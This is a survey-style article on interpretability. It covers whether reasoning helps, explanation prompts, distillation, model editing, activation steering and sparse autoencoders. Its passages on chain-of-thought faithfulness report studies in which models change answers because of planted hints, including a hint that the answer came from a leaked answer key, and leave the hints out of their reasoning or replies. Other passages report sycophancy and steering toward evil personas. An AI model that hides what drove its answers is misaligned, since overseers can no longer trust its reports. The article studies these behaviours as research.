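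Researchers can also compare a model's results with reasoning on and off, if its reasoning mode is still optional. These comparisons no longer support the rule that reasoning helps only with mathematics and logic. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy from 20.1% to 41.4% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and from 14.6% to 64.9% on FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts. Part of the gain may come from answering more often. Without reasoning, only 10.4% of GPT-5's FRAMES responses counted as hallucinations, so it seems to have declined most of the questions. Reasoning also made Gemini 2.5 Flash more accurate on SimpleQA, but its hallucination rate rose from 29.1% to 48.1%.

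Reasoning does not improve results on every task. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that on tasks about the characters in a word, such as recognising palindromes, reasoning made no difference to Gemma4-31B and lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score from 0.90 to 0.82 when the prompt contained one example. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on questions about what people believe or intend. The reasoning models did better on one benchmark, worse in every pairing on a second, and worse in most comparisons on a third. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark that includes 72 domains in which reasoning brings little or no benefit.

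### Attribution scores as hints in the prompt

Writing explanations for the worked examples shown to a model takes human effort. Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*, replaced the human-written explanations with attribution scores. Their method, AMPLIFY, calculates the scores on a small *proxy* model such as GPT-2, because calculating them on a large model takes a lot of computation and requires access to its internals.

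Suppose that a large model has to classify film reviews and wrongly labels "RRR movie has a great story and amazing visuals" as negative. AMPLIFY turns this mistake into a lesson in four steps (the numbers are invented):

1. Choose the proxy, usually after fine-tuning it on the task.
2. Collect examples that the large model gets wrong, and rank them by how confidently the proxy gets them wrong too. If the proxy gives "negative" a probability of 0.75 and "positive" 0.25, the review scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.
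3. Score each word's contribution to the *correct* label in the proxy. "Great" might get 0.41, "amazing" 0.38 and "story" 0.05.
4. Put the review in the prompt, followed by a sentence stating that the key words "great" and "amazing" are important clues for the answer "positive", and then the label. The new review that the model has to classify comes last.

The experiments used the five highest-scoring words. By default, each word was scored by multiplying the numbers that represent it by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the proxy's output is to each number. The table shows average accuracy over seven tasks, including sarcasm, logical fallacies and translation errors.

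| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with answers only | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Chain of thought, with human-written explanations | 58.0% | 62.9% |
| AMPLIFY, with examples picked at random | 59.3% | 62.0% |
| AMPLIFY, with the proxy's most confident errors | 67.2% | 72.7% |

Most of the gain disappears in the third row, which suggests that AMPLIFY works largely by choosing good examples. A decisive test would show the model the same difficult examples without the key words. *Self-AMPLIFY* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2024) came close to this with two 7-billion-parameter models, choosing examples the same way for prompts with and without AMPLIFY's key words. The key words raised accuracy in 16 of 20 comparisons and lowered it in three, with an average gain of 5.8 points. The models' own step-by-step explanations usually did better than key words scored on the same models.

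Some of the test sets were very small. The sarcasm results in both papers are consistent with a test set of 36 questions, so GPT-3.5's rise from 75.0% to 91.6% on that task would mean six more correct answers.

### Whether the explanation has to be right

If explanations work by supplying information, wrong ones should not help. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, using four models that do not reason by default, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives average accuracy. Each prompt contained six examples that the model had previously got wrong, except in the last column, where the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and gave no examples.

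| Task | Answers only | Self-written explanations | Explanations by o3-mini | Step by step, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 79.1% | 75.3% | 78.0% | 75.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.4% | 71.1% | 60.8% | 59.1% |
| Sarcasm | 58.7% | 55.6% | 81.4% | 75.2% |
| True-or-false expressions | 67.1% | 87.7% | 91.6% | 80.6% |
| Causal judgement | 61.9% | 65.0% | 65.4% | 64.8% |
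| School mathematics | 72.4% | 69.0% | 76.5% | 80.9% |

Explanations from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, helped greatly on two tasks and hurt performance on another. Human-written explanations, available for the first two tasks, made little difference compared with answers alone (77.3% and 72.6%).

Dhaini and colleagues then paired each example with an explanation written for a different question. On true-or-false expressions, accuracy with GPT-4o mini's explanations fell from 92.6% to 74.5%, removing most of the gain over answers alone. On sarcasm, accuracy with o3-mini's explanations fell only from 81.6% to 75.5%. That is still far above the 58.7% for answers alone, and almost the same as for step-by-step reasoning without examples.

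A likely reason is that these prompts also included an instruction to explain before answering. On the sarcasm task, much of the gain may have come from the model's own reasoning, with the examples mainly showing it the format. But the format was not enough, since self-written explanations did not help with sarcasm. Explanations from a completely different task lowered accuracy by an average of 7.5 points compared with matching ones, so the content also matters, though how much depends on the task.

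Extra length is also only a partial explanation. Ariel and colleagues used an LLM to check the requested answers for real reasoning steps. On school mathematics, the share of answers containing such a step accounted for 66% of the variation between models in how much requested answers outperformed forced ones. The share of long answers accounted for 41%. This is a correlation, but it suggests that working on the question helps more than restating it at length.

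### Training a small model on a large model's explanations

An explanation in a prompt takes up space every time the model runs. *Rationale distillation* uses explanations during training instead. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations from Large Language Models Make Small Reasoners Better*, had GPT-3 explain the answers to a set of training questions, and then trained T5, a much smaller model, on two tasks at once. One task was to answer the question directly, and the other was to write the explanation. The training minimised

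$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. When GPT-3 got a question wrong, the researchers could discard its explanation, or give it the correct answer and ask for a new one.

The gains were consistent but small when training data was plentiful. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions, the T5-base model improved from 63.1% to 64.5%, and a 3-billion-parameter version from 81.8% to 82.5%. With only 50 training questions, T5-base rose from 21.9%, barely better than guessing, to 29.3%. Li and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in which human-written explanations did not improve T5, perhaps because crowd workers' explanations were often inconsistent.

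GPT-3 did worse on these questions when it wrote an explanation before each answer (73.7%) than when it answered directly (80.6%). The same kind of explanation still helped when used to train T5, after the researchers had removed or replaced those that led to wrong answers. T5 then answered the test questions directly, without writing any reasoning that a reader could inspect.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later applied distillation to long reasoning by training small models on the output of its reasoning model R1. Unlike T5, these models write out their reasoning before answering.

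### The hint test

Researchers can test whether such reasoning is faithful by inserting a cue that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answers followed a pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

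The usual version for multiple-choice questions has four steps:

1. Ask the question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, count the hint as influential.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The score is

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{influential hints that the reasoning acknowledges}}{\text{all influential hints}}$$

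Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that when a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the hint was acknowledged in the model's reasoning 25% of the time. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 39%.

Young ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. The models acknowledged 69.7% of the 10,276 influential hints, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Size hardly mattered, but the kind of hint did:

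| What the hint stated | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. For the table, a judge model (Claude Sonnet 4) decided whether the reasoning *relied* on the hint. Young's other method, which first searched for keywords and accepted any match, gave a rate of 97.3% for the professor's opinion. The models evidently often noted the professor's view and then argued for the same answer on other grounds. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its 2025 rate. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader standard and updates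 to the model may explain the difference. Young also asked each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance, in which case the hint had no influence to acknowledge.

Users often see only the final reply. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the replies mentioned the hint. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the models were prompted to select one answer, so brief replies could explain some of it.

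Hints are artificial, and a high score applies only to the influence the experimenter inserted. But Arcuschin and colleagues found similar omissions in their loan test, which used ordinary-looking applications with no suggested answer planted in them.

### Answers that exist before the reasoning

Reasoning can also misrepresent *when* the model reached its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for the final answer at each point in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, using three methods:

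- A probe predicted the final answer from the activations so far.
- The researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer.
- Another LLM read the text so far and judged whether it had committed to an answer.

On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the early answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the reader could tell what the answer would be. In one example, R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90% throughout. The probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% in 215 of the 522 R1 responses the researchers checked.

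On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods instead started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured how differently the probe's and the reader's accuracy changed as the reasoning went on, with zero meaning that they rose together. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on difficult questions its reasoning lagged somewhat behind its activations.

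Even on MMLU, R1's answer could change during its reasoning. In a question about Python, the probe first predicted an answer that would have been right in Python 2. R1 then identified the question as being about Python 3, and its text and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. For a more practical measure of how much the remaining steps matter, the researchers ended R1's reasoning on MMLU as soon as the probe was 95% confident. This kept 97% of the accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens.

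In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe on a model's activations to predict whether it would use a software tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. They then steered the model by changing its activations along the direction for this decision, which reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. After a reversal, the model's reasoning often justified the new choice. This is good evidence that an early decision can shape the reasoning, although steering may push a model into an unusual state.

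*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a similar result for hints. Mirtaheri and Belkin found that probes applied before a model began reasoning predicted whether it would use a hint, and were as accurate as an LLM that read the entire reasoning.

Models do not always decide before they reason. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to act or hold back. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, about the same as a method that used only the input text, and 0.976 at the end. The paper warns that a probe at the end may only pick up what the model has just written, so agreement with the stated reason does not show that the reason existed earlier.

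### Why useful reasoning can omit the cause

Reasoning improves an answer by giving the model better text from which to predict its next tokens. It can do this without being a faithful explanation, which would have to include whatever decided the answer. Suppose a physics question has two defensible readings, and the model normally picks the one that leads to answer B. When the prompt includes a hint that a professor favours C, the model adopts the other reading and correctly calculates C. Changing a number in the calculation would change the answer, but the reasoning leaves out the hint that led the model to choose that reading.

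Boppana and colleagues suggest that training encourages this pattern. It mainly rewards reasoning models for correct final answers. Relevant and true steps tend to help models reach those answers, so the reasoning usually contains such steps, but training offers no comparable reward for being brief or for revealing that the model chose its answer early.

Explanations in prompts show even more clearly that an explanation does not have to be faithful to be useful. AMPLIFY's key words come from a different model and support an answer that the large model did not give. Dhaini and colleagues likewise told each model the correct answer to a question it had got wrong and asked it to explain that answer. This explanation could not describe why the model had answered as it did, but on average it was more helpful than the model's explanation of its own wrong answer.

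They also tried choosing self-written explanations by their scores on two tests of faithfulness. Compared with choosing at random, using the highest-scoring explanations raised average accuracy by only about one point, and using the lowest-scoring ones reduced it by about four. On sarcasm, the explanations that scored lowest on one of the tests raised accuracy by 11 points. The two tests disagreed about roughly half of the explanations, so these results are weak evidence about faithfulness itself, but they give no reason to treat a rise in accuracy as a sign of faithfulness.

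Experiments on the reasoning text have a similar limit. Young describes work by Lanham and colleagues (2023), who cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) plants a reason in the reasoning, such as an excuse for leaving Einstein out of an answer, to test whether the model will disclose its influence. It concludes that the planted reasons affect the answers but the models don't disclose this. Such experiments can show that the written steps affect the answer. In the physics example, they would confirm that the calculation matters but would not reveal the professor's influence. Finding that requires changing the input, as the auditor did with the loan applicant's postcode.

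## Locating faults inside a language model and repairing them

Changing a prompt can reveal that a professor's hint decided an answer, but not which part of the network turned the hint into that answer. An engineer who wants to repair the network would like to know. Most repairs that use interpretability follow the sequence in the title of *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, the survey by Zhang and colleagues:

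1. Locate the layers, neurons or directions behind a behaviour.
2. Change them, either permanently by editing weights or temporarily by altering activations as the model runs.
3. Measure the behaviour again and check for side effects.

The right check for side effects depends on the repair. Researchers who make a model refuse more dangerous requests should also count how many harmless ones it now refuses. Those who edit a fact should check whether the model still gets unrelated facts right and writes fluently.

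A repair can succeed at all three steps and still be pointless if adding a sentence to the prompt would have worked as well. It must therefore also outperform the simplest method that doesn't use interpretability, after accounting for the side effects of both.

### Finding where a model recalls a fact

*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to find where a model recalls facts, such as that the Space Needle, a tower, is in Seattle. Their version needs three kinds of run:

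1. **Clean:** the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researchers store every activation.
2. **Corrupted:** they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. **Patched:** they repeat the corrupted run but restore one clean activation, at layer $l$ and token $i$.

The *indirect effect* is the probability that this one activation brings back:

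$$\text{IE}(l,i) = p_{\text{patched}}(\text{Seattle}) - p_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Suppose the corrupted run gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.05. If restoring the activation at "Needle" in one layer raises that probability to 0.55, the effect is 0.50. If restoring the activation at "is" raises it only to 0.06, that activation carries almost no information about the city.

Each layer of a language model contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a *feed-forward block*, which processes each token separately. Meng and colleagues found large effects in the feed-forward blocks at the tokens of the subject, "Space Needle", and in later attention blocks at the last token of the prompt. They concluded that the feed-forward blocks retrieve the fact and attention then carries it to the last token, where the model outputs the city.

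Patching takes one run per activation. For a model with 48 layers and a prompt of 10 tokens, that is 480 runs for a single fact. Gradients give a faster estimate. If $F$ is the output and $o$ is one number inside the network, the effect of setting $o$ to zero is roughly

$$F(o) - F(0) \approx o \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial o}$$

One backward pass through the network gives this estimate for every such number at once. The estimate can be badly wrong where the output has levelled off. For example, if $F = \min(o, 1)$ and $o = 4$, a small change in $o$ doesn't change $F$, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero, but setting $o$ to 0 would lower $F$ from 1 to 0. *Integrated gradients* fix this by averaging the gradient as $o$ goes from 0 to 4. The average is 0.25, and multiplying it by 4 gives the correct effect of 1.

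Another shortcut is to train a probe at each layer and see where it identifies the city most accurately, although the model may not use the information there. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using gradients and probes to shortlist candidates, and interventions such as patching to confirm them. Even patching has a weakness, because it mixes two runs and puts the network in a state that no real prompt would produce.

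### Rewriting one fact

Meng and colleagues then tried to change the fact where they had found it. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats the last weight matrix of a feed-forward block, $W$, as a memory that takes a vector $k$ and outputs $Wk$. At the last token of "Space Needle", $k$ works like a key that identifies the tower, and $Wk$ contains what the block retrieves about it.

To move the tower to Paris, the editor takes three steps:

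1. Run the model on several texts that mention the Space Needle, and average the keys at the last token of its name. Call the result $k^*$.
2. Use gradient descent to find an output $u^*$ that makes the model complete the sentence with "Paris", with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be.
3. Change $W$ so that $k^*$ now produces $u^*$, while the outputs for other keys change as little as possible.

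The third step has an exact solution:

$$W' = W + \frac{(u^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}$$

$C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over a large sample of ordinary text, so it records which keys are common. Multiplying both sides by $k^*$ confirms that $W'k^* = u^*$. The added matrix is one column times one row, which is what "rank one" means. It can therefore push outputs in only one direction, $u^* - Wk^*$, and how far it pushes depends on the key. Any other key $k$ receives this fraction of the full change:

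$$s(k) = \frac{k^{*\top} C^{-1} k}{k^{*\top} C^{-1} k^*}$$

Suppose keys have two coordinates, and the first is usually about three times as large as the second, so $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With $k^* = (1, 1)$, the key $(1, 0)$ receives 10% of the change and $(0, 1)$ receives 90%. Without $C$, both would receive 50%. The formula therefore changes the output less for the keys that ordinary text uses most than for rare ones.

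ROME changes one matrix in one layer, and the change lasts until someone reverses it. In 2023, Meng and colleagues extended the approach to large batches of facts by spreading the updates over several layers.

### Facts that should change too

Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris does not guarantee that it will also place the tower in France, say that visitors pay in euros, or drop it from lists of Seattle's landmarks. Step 2 rewards only the word "Paris", so answers about the currency change only if later layers happen to derive them from the new output. A question about Seattle's landmarks does not mention the tower, so the model never produces $k^*$ while reading it and can still name the Space Needle.

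In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing a fact in a model also changes its answers to related questions. The leading editing methods did not change these answers consistently. A baseline that stated the new fact in the prompt, without editing the model, scored best.

This result weakens the case for model editing, because putting the new fact in the prompt requires no knowledge of the network. However, the fact takes up space in every prompt where it might matter, and a company with thousands of corrections would need a search system to pick the relevant ones. An edit, once made, avoids both problems. But putting the facts in the prompt is the better repair when there are only a few and their consequences matter.

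### Does the location tell you where to edit?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Hase and colleagues, challenges the inference that patching had found the right place because ROME's edit there worked. A successful edit does not show that editing works better where the patching effect is stronger, or that editing another part of the network could not change the behaviour. Testing these claims requires also editing places where the patching effect is weaker.

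Hase and colleagues found that the patching effect did not predict which layer was best to edit. They could change a fact by editing layers other than the ones where it appeared to be stored.

This removes one of the main practical reasons for locating a fact, because an editor could try each layer on a few test facts and keep the one that works best, without any patching. The patching results can still be right. Patching finds an activation that is enough to restore the old answer, while an edit needs a place where a new vector can override that answer. Many layers may work for this, because each one adds its output to a running total that all later layers take as input.

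The same doubt applies to repairs that fine-tune only the parts that seem responsible for a fault. Zhang and colleagues describe a repair in which researchers traced sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) to about 4% of a model's attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. Training only those heads reduced sycophancy and preserved general reasoning better than standard instruction tuning did. But training *any* 4% of the heads might preserve reasoning better than training the whole model. Only a comparison with randomly chosen heads would show how much choosing those particular heads helped.

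### Adding a direction to the activations

Steering leaves the weights alone. Its simplest form adds the same vector $v$ to every activation $h$ at a chosen layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the other way. The commonest way to get $v$ is to collect examples that show the behaviour and examples that do not, record the activations for both, and subtract the averages:

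$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{h \in P} h \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{h \in N} h$$

$P$ holds the activations from the positive examples and $N$ those from the negative ones. Suppose activations have two coordinates, the first tracking honesty and the second formality. Two honest answers give (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two dishonest ones give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), and their difference is $v = (3, -1)$. This vector makes answers more honest. It also makes them less formal, but only because the dishonest examples happened to be more formal. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and many of them can differ by accident between the two sets of examples.

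Other methods avoid the subtraction. Steering with an SAE uses the direction of a feature that the SAE has already learned. A researcher can also train $v$ by gradient descent, so that adding it makes the desired responses more probable. (Developers sometimes steer during training as well, or use probes as rewards.)

Larger values of $\alpha$ usually strengthen the behaviour at first, but they also obscure the rest of the activation. If $h$ has length 10 and the added vector is perpendicular to it, the cosine similarity between the new activation and the old is 0.71 when the added vector has length 10, and 0.24 when it has length 40. At length 40, the later layers receive almost the same vector at every token, whatever the user wrote.

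Zhang and colleagues describe side effects that are harder to foresee. In one study, steering a model towards joy made it worse at protecting privacy, and steering it towards anger made it more toxic.

### Small changes with large effects

The survey describes successes in several areas where researchers had to change very little of the model. Switching off 0.13% of the neurons in multilingual models destroyed their ability to write in other languages. When another group silenced neurons that respond mainly to Chinese, the model switched to English. In a study of efficient training, fine-tuning 0.01% of a model's parameters, in the layers with the most influential attention heads, significantly improved its understanding. In reasoning, models with a single trained steering vector matched models that had gone through full reinforcement learning.

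These percentages measure the size of the intervention, not the improvement. Breaking an ability is also much easier than improving it, so the 0.13% result shows that those neurons are necessary, but not that anyone can use them to make the model write better Korean. The reasoning result is good evidence that a small change can have a large effect, but reinforcement learning found that vector without anyone having to understand the model's reasoning first.

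*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compares steering with prompting more directly. Its steering method outperformed prompting for all three models on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and on tests of personality and emotion. Prompting was better at making a model bring up a particular topic.

### Steering against prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the best-known benchmark for steering, tests that last task. Its 500 concepts, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, come from automatically written labels of SAE features. The steering methods had to make two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, work each concept into answers to ordinary instructions. Most of the trained methods learned from 144 examples per concept, half of them positive. For the prompting baseline, an LLM wrote a short instruction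 for each concept.

A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept ($c$), for relevance to the instruction ($r$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

A fluent answer that fully expresses the concept but is only loosely relevant scores $3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5$. If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is also zero. This matters because stronger steering made answers less relevant for every method. The researchers chose the best strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

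The last column shows how well each method detects a concept in a text. It gives the chance that a randomly chosen text containing the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes a small change to activations) | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tunes a small addition to the weights) | 0.615 | – |
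| ReFT-r1 (trains one direction to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature that best separates the examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

The SAE features did badly at steering, and weak detection does not explain why. In the second SAE row, choosing features by how well they separated the examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The linear probe was also one of the worst at steering, despite being among the best detectors.

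The last row is almost as damaging, because a classifier that only counts words, with no access to the model, detected concepts about as well as the best SAE feature. But the classifier's score is probably inflated, since an LLM wrote the positive examples and may have used telltale words that real texts would lack.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs for detection in settings where they seemed more likely to help. They trained classifiers on SAE features with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. Ready-made concepts ought to help most when there is little to learn from. SAE classifiers beat ordinary ones on some datasets, but adding them to the pool from which a classifier was chosen did not consistently improve results.

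Neither result rules out using SAEs to discover concepts that nobody thought to look for. But once an auditor has found such a concept, a plain probe or a difference of averages is probably better at detecting it.

### How SAE researchers replied

AxBench partly tests how accurately SAE features are labeled. Its concepts came from those labels, so if a label is wrong, the SAE method steers with a feature that never represented the concept, while the other methods learn from new examples of whatever the label describes. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels account for some of the SAEs' weak performance. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that many of the concepts are very narrow and that the prompts were sampled at random rather than designed to test each concept.

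*SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) argues that researchers should choose features by their effect on the model's *output*. They usually choose a feature whose label, written from the texts that activate it, matches the desired behaviour. Choosing by output effect instead closed most of the gap with the other methods. This fits earlier evidence from Paulo and colleagues that some features have a recognisable effect but no clear trigger.

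Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the LLM-written labels with topic tags that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They ran Gemma-2-9B on the posts and matched each SAE feature to the tag, such as "baseball", that best predicted when it fired. With these labels, SAE steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several of the sites, but it still fell short of prompting.

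The comparison with LoRA favours the SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches from each site, so they tested concepts for which the SAE had a good feature. A user who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find that the SAE has no good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen's topics were also easier, since prompting scored higher on them too, while the LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts.

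The two replies also differ on what went wrong. One of Jørgensen and Hansen's filters measured each feature's effect on the output, and removing it made only a modest difference. Better labels may therefore matter more than the earlier paper suggests, at least for common topics. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found another problem: the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering.

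Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering a form of "*controlled* damage" and doubt that it is useful in production. They see its value in research, where a successful intervention is evidence that a feature's label describes what the feature does.

### Copying what a prompt does

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, asked why prompting works so much better. They ran a model on the same response with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, while ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method, PSR (prompt steering replacement), lets the strength vary:

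$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,v, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)$$

Training sets $v$, $w$ and $b$ so that the steered activations match those the prompt produces. If $w \cdot h + b$ is negative at a token, the method does not steer the activation there.

A version that does this at every layer beat prompting on AxBench, scoring 0.871 against 0.731 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 against 1.075 on Gemma-2-9B. A constant vector at every layer, also trained to imitate the prompt, scored 0.783 and 1.053, so most of the improvement over older methods did not depend on varying the strength. The higher scores came from expressing the concept more strongly, but the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant.

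PSR also did well at giving models an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating persona. At the same level of coherence, it produced these traits more strongly than prompting did in all three models tested, though the lead was about one point out of 100 in two of them and 12 points in the third. However, PSR can only learn from a prompt that already works. It is a more efficient way to apply such a prompt, but it can't help with a behaviour that no prompt can produce.

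### Counting more of the side effects

AxBench's score covers only relevance and fluency. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. They also measured knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), and averaged eleven of these measures into one figure for side effects.

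For most methods with an adjustable strength, side effects grew as the target behaviour became stronger. No activation steering method, including PSR, expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. The averaging treats a loss in mathematics as equal to a loss in fluency, which may not suit every user.

The table shows four methods on Gemma-2-2B. Each cell gives the result for English prompts, then the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. All figures are changes on the 0-to-2 scales.

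| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| PSR at every layer | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

The simplest steering method, in the last row, lost almost as much relevance in English as it gained in the concept. In the other languages it lost twice as much as it gained, so testing it only in English would have missed most of the harm.

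PSR is harder to judge because it reduced relevance over four times as much as prompting in English did, but also expressed the concept more strongly. Someone who needs that extra strength and can accept less relevant answers has a reason to use it. Yang and colleagues likewise see the adjustable strength as steering's main remaining advantage. They also found that weak steering sometimes improved unrelated measures, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain, so the side effects are not all random damage.

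### Using a prompt and a vector together

Steering can be combined with prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte tested format instructions that a program can check, such as how many sections an answer should have. They put the instruction in the prompt, steered with a vector for that type of instruction, or did both. The table gives the share of answers that followed the instruction, using the single-layer version of PSR for steering. The last column gives a judge's coherence score out of 100, with the prompt alone and with the prompt and steering together.

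| Model | Prompt | Steering | Both | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5% | 62.8% | 89.8% | 84.6 → 82.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8% | 54.9% | 83.2% | 88.6 → 84.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8% | 62.7% | 85.5% | 81.5 → 75.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7% | 66.1% | 93.1% | 94.8 → 94.6 |

Steering alone was at a disadvantage because one vector per type of instruction cannot specify details such as whether the user wants two sections or three. On instructions that don't need such details, steering alone beat prompting on two of the four models.

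Combining steering with the prompt gives the strongest practical result for steering here. It improved on the prompt alone by 7 to 24 percentage points, with a small loss of coherence on most models. However, the experiment did not compare it with another simple method, which is to check each answer's format with a program and run the model again whenever the format is wrong.

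## Inspecting preference data before training on it

Editing and steering deal with a fault after a model has learned it, but developers can also look for the fault in the training data and try to prevent it. Many faults come from *preference data*, pairs of answers to the same prompt in which a person or another model has marked one answer as better. Developers train on these pairs to make a model more helpful and safer, but the mark does not record why one answer was better. *BiasReducer* (2026) points out that the preferred answer may be both longer and more confident than the rejected one. A model trained on many such pairs may become long-winded and overconfident, even if the judges cared only about accuracy.

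Developers often discover side effects like flattery or heavy formatting only when they test the finished model. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) describes a method developed at the interpretability company Goodfire to look for them earlier. It uses an SAE to find concepts that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, and a person then chooses which of these concepts the model may learn.

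### Subtracting a concept from the reward

In theory, preference training gives each answer $y$ a reward $r(y)$ and looks for a model that earns high rewards without moving too far from the starting model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives the answer and $\pi(y)$ is the trained model's probability, training maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

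The second sum measures how far the model has moved, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. The two sums combine into one:

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This is largest when $\pi(y)$ is proportional to the denominator, so the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

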